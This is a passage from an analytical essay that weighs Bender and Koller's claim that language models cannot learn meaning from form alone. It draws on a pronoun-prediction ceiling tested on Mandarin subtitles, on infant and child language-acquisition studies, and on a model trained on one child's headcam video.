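Here |M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. For the message about lunch or the car, H₂(0.25) is about 0.81 and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the right-hand side is 0.25. No other value of p satisfies the inequality. This limit applies to any system that works from the utterance alone, whatever its design or training.

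To test the theorem on real language, Cheng and Cotterell used about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell who is meant, and a pronoun was missing from 20.3% of the lines. The task was to pick the pronoun from 12 possibilities, whether or not it appeared in the line. A simple rule, copying the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessing "I", was right 85% of the time. The theorem implied a maximum accuracy of 93% or 94%. Small classifiers that used the internal representations of six language and vision-language models did little better than the simple rule.

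As the theorem requires, no model exceeded the ceiling, but none came close either. The rule can copy the pronoun in about 80% of the lines, so its overall score means it got only about a quarter of the missing pronouns right, while the ceiling would allow about two thirds. Something other than the theorem must therefore have limited the models' scores. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think stronger models might get closer.

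Cheng and Cotterell count everything except the current utterance as context, including the earlier conversation, so the theorem limits a text model less than it may seem to. In one of their examples, a speaker who has just had dinner with a friend asks in Mandarin whether the friend has chewing gum and leaves out "you". A model that sees only this line has to guess who is meant, and a fluent Mandarin speaker would face the same limit. If the script also contains the friend's previous remark, the model may find the answer there. The theorem therefore supports Bender and Koller's distinction between what a sentence means and what its speaker wants, but it can't show that a system trained on text fails to learn what the words mean.

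## Does the way children learn language show that text is not enough?

Unlike the learners in Bender and Koller's scenarios, children do learn language, and people often cite them in defense of language models. They argue that if a child can learn a language just by listening to it, a machine that takes in enough language might do the same. Bender and Koller reply that, according to research on children, listening is not enough. In their account, children learn by interacting with other people in a shared physical world. This takes joint attention, in which child and caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it, and the ability to guess what the other person wants to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that children don't learn meaning from form alone, and that "we should not expect machines to do so either".

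This argument depends on what the studies found and on whether findings about children apply to machines. Some of the evidence is thin. Bender and Koller cite Dutch children who chose to watch German television and still didn't learn German, but their source, a 1976 paper by Catherine Snow and colleagues, mentions this only in passing. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* gives a more specific case, in which deaf parents tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English through television.

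Television is also an odd test of learning from form alone, because it shows people, objects and actions along with the words. If children can't learn from it, then seeing what the words refer to isn't enough. Bender and Koller's thesis doesn't require that stronger claim, since they accept that a machine might learn meaning from text with some grounding.

### What babies learned from live speakers

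The best-known experiment Bender and Koller cite is about speech sounds. Young babies can hear the differences between sounds in all the world's languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get worse at telling foreign sounds apart. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes in the United States. One group had twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

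The researchers then tested whether the babies noticed a change between two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the control group 56.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

Two more groups heard recordings of the same Mandarin speakers, one on video and the other as sound only. Neither did better than the babies who had heard only English, although the recordings contained about 50,000 syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions. The groups were small, with 10 to 15 babies each completing the study.

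Kuhl offers two explanations for this result in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* (2007), the paper that Bender and Koller cite for it. The first is that a live person may hold a baby's attention better. Observers rated the babies' visual attention on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.5 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Babies also watched the door expectantly before live sessions. Only the second explanation involves what the speaker means. It is that a live speaker provides information by looking at the toy or picture they are talking about, which may help the baby pick out words.

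Whichever is right, the babies learned a distinction between sounds, and sounds are form. Nobody tested whether they had learned what any Mandarin word meant, so the experiment can't show that meaning is harder to learn than form.

The experiment is also a poor guide to what machines can learn. Kuhl points out that the statistical cues in the sound were the same in the live and recorded sessions, so the babies who heard recordings failed to use information they had. Bender and Koller argue instead that the information a language model would need to learn meaning is missing from its training text. Kuhl also wrote in 2007 that no machine could work out a language's set of distinctive sounds from speech. Models such as Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, from 2020, have since learned many of these distinctions from unlabeled recordings, without a live tutor.

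Babies can learn some patterns passively. Kuhl describes an experiment in which two minutes of recorded syllables changed which sounds babies could tell apart. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* mentions one-year-olds who regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by hearing a CD at home. But the same paper cites a study in which infants watching educational videos learned the featured words only if a parent interacted with them.

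An experiment with video chat is more relevant to Bender and Koller's argument, because it tested whether children learned what words mean. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. Some children learned from a person in the room, some from a person on a video call who could respond to them, and some from a recording of a call with another child. Only the children whose teacher responded to them learned the verbs, whether the teacher was in the room or on a video call.

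### Attention to the same thing

Bender and Koller emphasize joint attention as one way a responsive partner could help children learn language. In *Joint attention and early language* (1986), Tomasello and Farrar filmed 24 children playing with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. Children had larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers talked more about objects the child was already attending to, and smaller ones if their mothers more often tried to redirect their attention. These correlations appeared only for talk during episodes of joint attention.

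The causation behind a correlation like this could run the other way, since a child who knows many words may be easier to follow. But Tomasello and Farrar also did an experiment, which Bender and Koller leave out. An adult taught new words to ten 17-month-olds, who learned a word better when it named something they were already attending to.

This still doesn't show that the children were working out what the adult intended. Suppose a child is looking at a ball when an adult says "cup" to draw attention to a cup. A learner that just links each word to whatever it is looking at will make a mistake here, but will get the link right when the adult says "ball". Naming what the child is already looking at therefore gives cleaner data to any learner, including one with no idea that other people have intentions.

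Baldwin and colleagues (1996), in *Infants' Reliance on a Social Criterion for Establishing Word-Object Relations*, tested the two explanations against each other. Infants heard a new word while they were examining a new toy. The speaker either sat in view, attending to the toy, or spoke from out of sight. The word and the toy occurred together equally often in both conditions, so a learner that only linked sights to sounds should have learned the word equally well in both. But infants of 18 to 20 months learned it only when they could see the speaker attending to the toy.

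This is Bender and Koller's best evidence that children use a speaker's intent to learn words. But it concerns children who already know some words, and they may have become choosy about what counts as naming. Bergelson and Swingley (2012) describe the prominent hypothesis that babies can't truly learn words until they grasp what speakers intend to refer to. They found that babies of six to nine months already understood some common words for foods and body parts.

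That is before babies seem to understand where others are looking. In *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*, Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) had an adult sit in front of 96 babies and turn silently toward one of two toys, with her eyes either open or closed. At 10 and 11 months, babies followed the turn more often when her eyes were open, but at 9 months it made no difference. The 9-month-olds still followed her head movement, which could help babies find what an adult is talking about. But following a head turn is a much simpler skill than joint attention as Bender and Koller define it, in which both people are aware that they share a focus.

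Brooks and Meltzoff also asked parents to fill in vocabulary checklists months later. Babies who had looked at the correct toy while making a sound understood an average of 337 words at 18 months, compared with 195 for the rest. The result comes from only 24 children. Neither looking nor making a sound predicted on its own how many words a child understood, and even the combination didn't reliably predict how many words a child said.

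Other studies support a general link between joint attention and vocabulary. The review *Do the Eyes Have It?* lists several, including one in which responding to joint attention at 14 months predicted language at 24 months even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive development. But a skill can speed up learning without being necessary for it, and some children who lack joint attention still learn what words mean.

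### Children who learn in other ways

In many communities, adults rarely talk to babies, but the babies learn the language anyway. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) reports that infants in a Tseltal Maya community in Mexico knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing other people. Similarly, Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found in 2001 that children of two and a half in the United States learned new words as well by overhearing them as when an adult spoke to them directly.

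A child who overhears a greeting can still watch two people meet and see how they behave. The evidence from overhearing counts against the claim that children need a caregiver to share attention with them, but it doesn't show that they can learn language without observing the situation or guessing what the speakers are trying to do.

Some autistic children are harder to fit into Bender and Koller's account, because they often engage less in joint attention. Mikhail Kissine and colleagues have described autistic children in Tunisia who speak the formal Arabic of television programs, which people around them don't use in everyday conversation. In the interview study *What do autistic children who are interested in letters and numbers do*, a mother said that her daughter, who was nearly four, had learned English on her own from nursery rhymes, starting at 18 months, but a parent's report can't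 show how much of it she understood.

Learning from screens may not be limited to autistic children either. *Screen language dominance*, a case study of a Swedish speaker who describes their memory as "completely English", cites evidence from Swedish preschools that other children may also use English in everyday communication. It notes that nobody has properly studied how proficient such children can become. This makes the remark about Dutch children and German television look even less reliable as a general rule. But these children, too, could see what was happening on the screen.

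Children born blind lack that visual information. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* compares 36 of them, aged 14 to 57 months, with 72 sighted children who could say about as many words. The blind children were 32 months old on average and the sighted children 24, because most blind children build vocabulary more slowly. The blind children said some words for things they couldn't perceive, but they were less likely than the sighted children to say highly visual words like "blue".

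Researchers have long disagreed about what such words mean to a blind person. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* recounts that the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth asked blind children to list attributes of various objects. Those blind from birth gave visual attributes in 48% of their answers. He took this as a sign of "verbalism", the use of words without experience of what they describe, and thought it seriously harmed their thinking. Later studies weakened his conclusion, and one found no difference between the word associations of blind and sighted children.

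Cutsforth's worry resembles Bender and Koller's about language models, and its fate suggests that we should be cautious about calling a word empty because the speaker lacks one kind of experience. In 2021, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas used the writings of Helen Keller and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that people don't need any particular sense to develop concepts. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), Bender objects that he can't show that language models are like people, and that comparing them to blind and deafblind people dehumanizes those people. The evidence so far supports her first point. A blind child can hold a cup, feel the rain and talk with a parent about both, so the child's success shows that people can learn language without sight, but not that they can learn it without any connection to the world.

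### A model trained on one child's experience

Children get sight, touch and company all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these are essential for learning language. Researchers can choose which of them to give a model. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly generic neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at various times between 6 and 25 months of age. They trained it to match images from the video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time.

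The model then had to choose which of four pictures showed a named thing, such as a ball or a car. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A new model trained on shuffled data, in which the words no longer matched what the child was seeing, did little better than chance. CLIP, which was trained on far more data, scored only about five percentage points higher than the original model.

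The model never interacted with anyone and had no built-in way to represent what speakers intend. It learned by connecting words to sights that occurred at about the same time, which Baldwin's infants did not do. So a machine can learn what some words refer to without the social skills that Bender and Koller consider essential for children.

Interaction still shaped the data. People were talking to the child about things he could see, and the camera turned with his head. Trueswell and colleagues (2016) had adults watch silent clips of parents talking to young children and guess which word the parent had said at a marked moment. Shifting that moment by only one or two seconds made the guesses significantly less accurate. The network may have needed no social skills partly because the parents had used theirs to choose and time their words.

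The shuffled version also supports Bender and Koller's view that the pairing of words with the world carries information. It doesn't show that unpaired data is useless, because this model, unlike the systems tested on unconnected photographs, had no method for matching the shapes of two separate maps. The task covered only names for visible things, which is a different problem from guessing what somebody wants when they say "It's ready."

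Other research trains models on text alone, but only on roughly as much as a child might hear while growing up. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, sets the limit at 100 million words or fewer. Many of its tests are about grammar, so good results mainly show how much form a model can learn from so little text. In 2025, the organizers added a track in which a model can learn by interacting with another language model. This could show whether feedback helps, but both models have access only to language, so it can't replace a test of grounding.

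### From children to machines

The research on children gives Bender and Koller a good reply to the claim they were answering, that language models can learn meaning because children learn it just by listening. That claim is wrong about children. Even the Tseltal infants and the children who learned from screens had a world to observe, so their success doesn't suggest that text alone is enough. This reply holds even if joint attention turns out to be helpful but not necessary.

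Bender and Koller go further when they say that we shouldn't expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. No child in these studies had only form to learn from, so the studies don't show what such a learner could do. Their argument also assumes that a machine needs whatever a child needs. Speech models that learn sounds from recordings are a counterexample, as is the network that learned nouns from one child's camera. A large language model also trains on far more words than a child ever hears, and could find patterns in them that no child has enough data to find. The Java and photograph cases raise the question of whether those patterns are enough for meaning, and we can't answer it from the way children learn.

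In the Gradient Dissent podcast interview *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender explained more specifically how the two kinds of learner differ. The host, Lukas Biewald, said he had learned a lot of mathematics from words alone and wondered why the octopus couldn't learn about catapults that way. Bender answered that people can learn about things they have never experienced because they already have a language, while the octopus "never got that initial grounding".

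An experiment by Ganea, Shutts and colleagues (2007) shows how early children can do what Bender describes. Infants learned a name for a toy, and later, when the toy was out of sight, an adult told them it had become wet. At 22 months, but not at 19, they could then identify the toy by its wetness, which they had only heard about. The children had learned the name with the toy in front of them, so this fits her explanation. The experiment shows that a little grounding lets a learner get a lot from language, but not how little is enough or whether the grounding has to come first, as it does for a child.

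Bender still uses the comparison with children. On a slide in her February 2026 lecture, she writes that "comparisons to child language acquisition are misleading", because children learn through rich social interaction. That is a fair answer to someone who cites children as a reason to believe in language models, but if children and models are too different to compare, the way children learn is also no reason to expect the models to fail.
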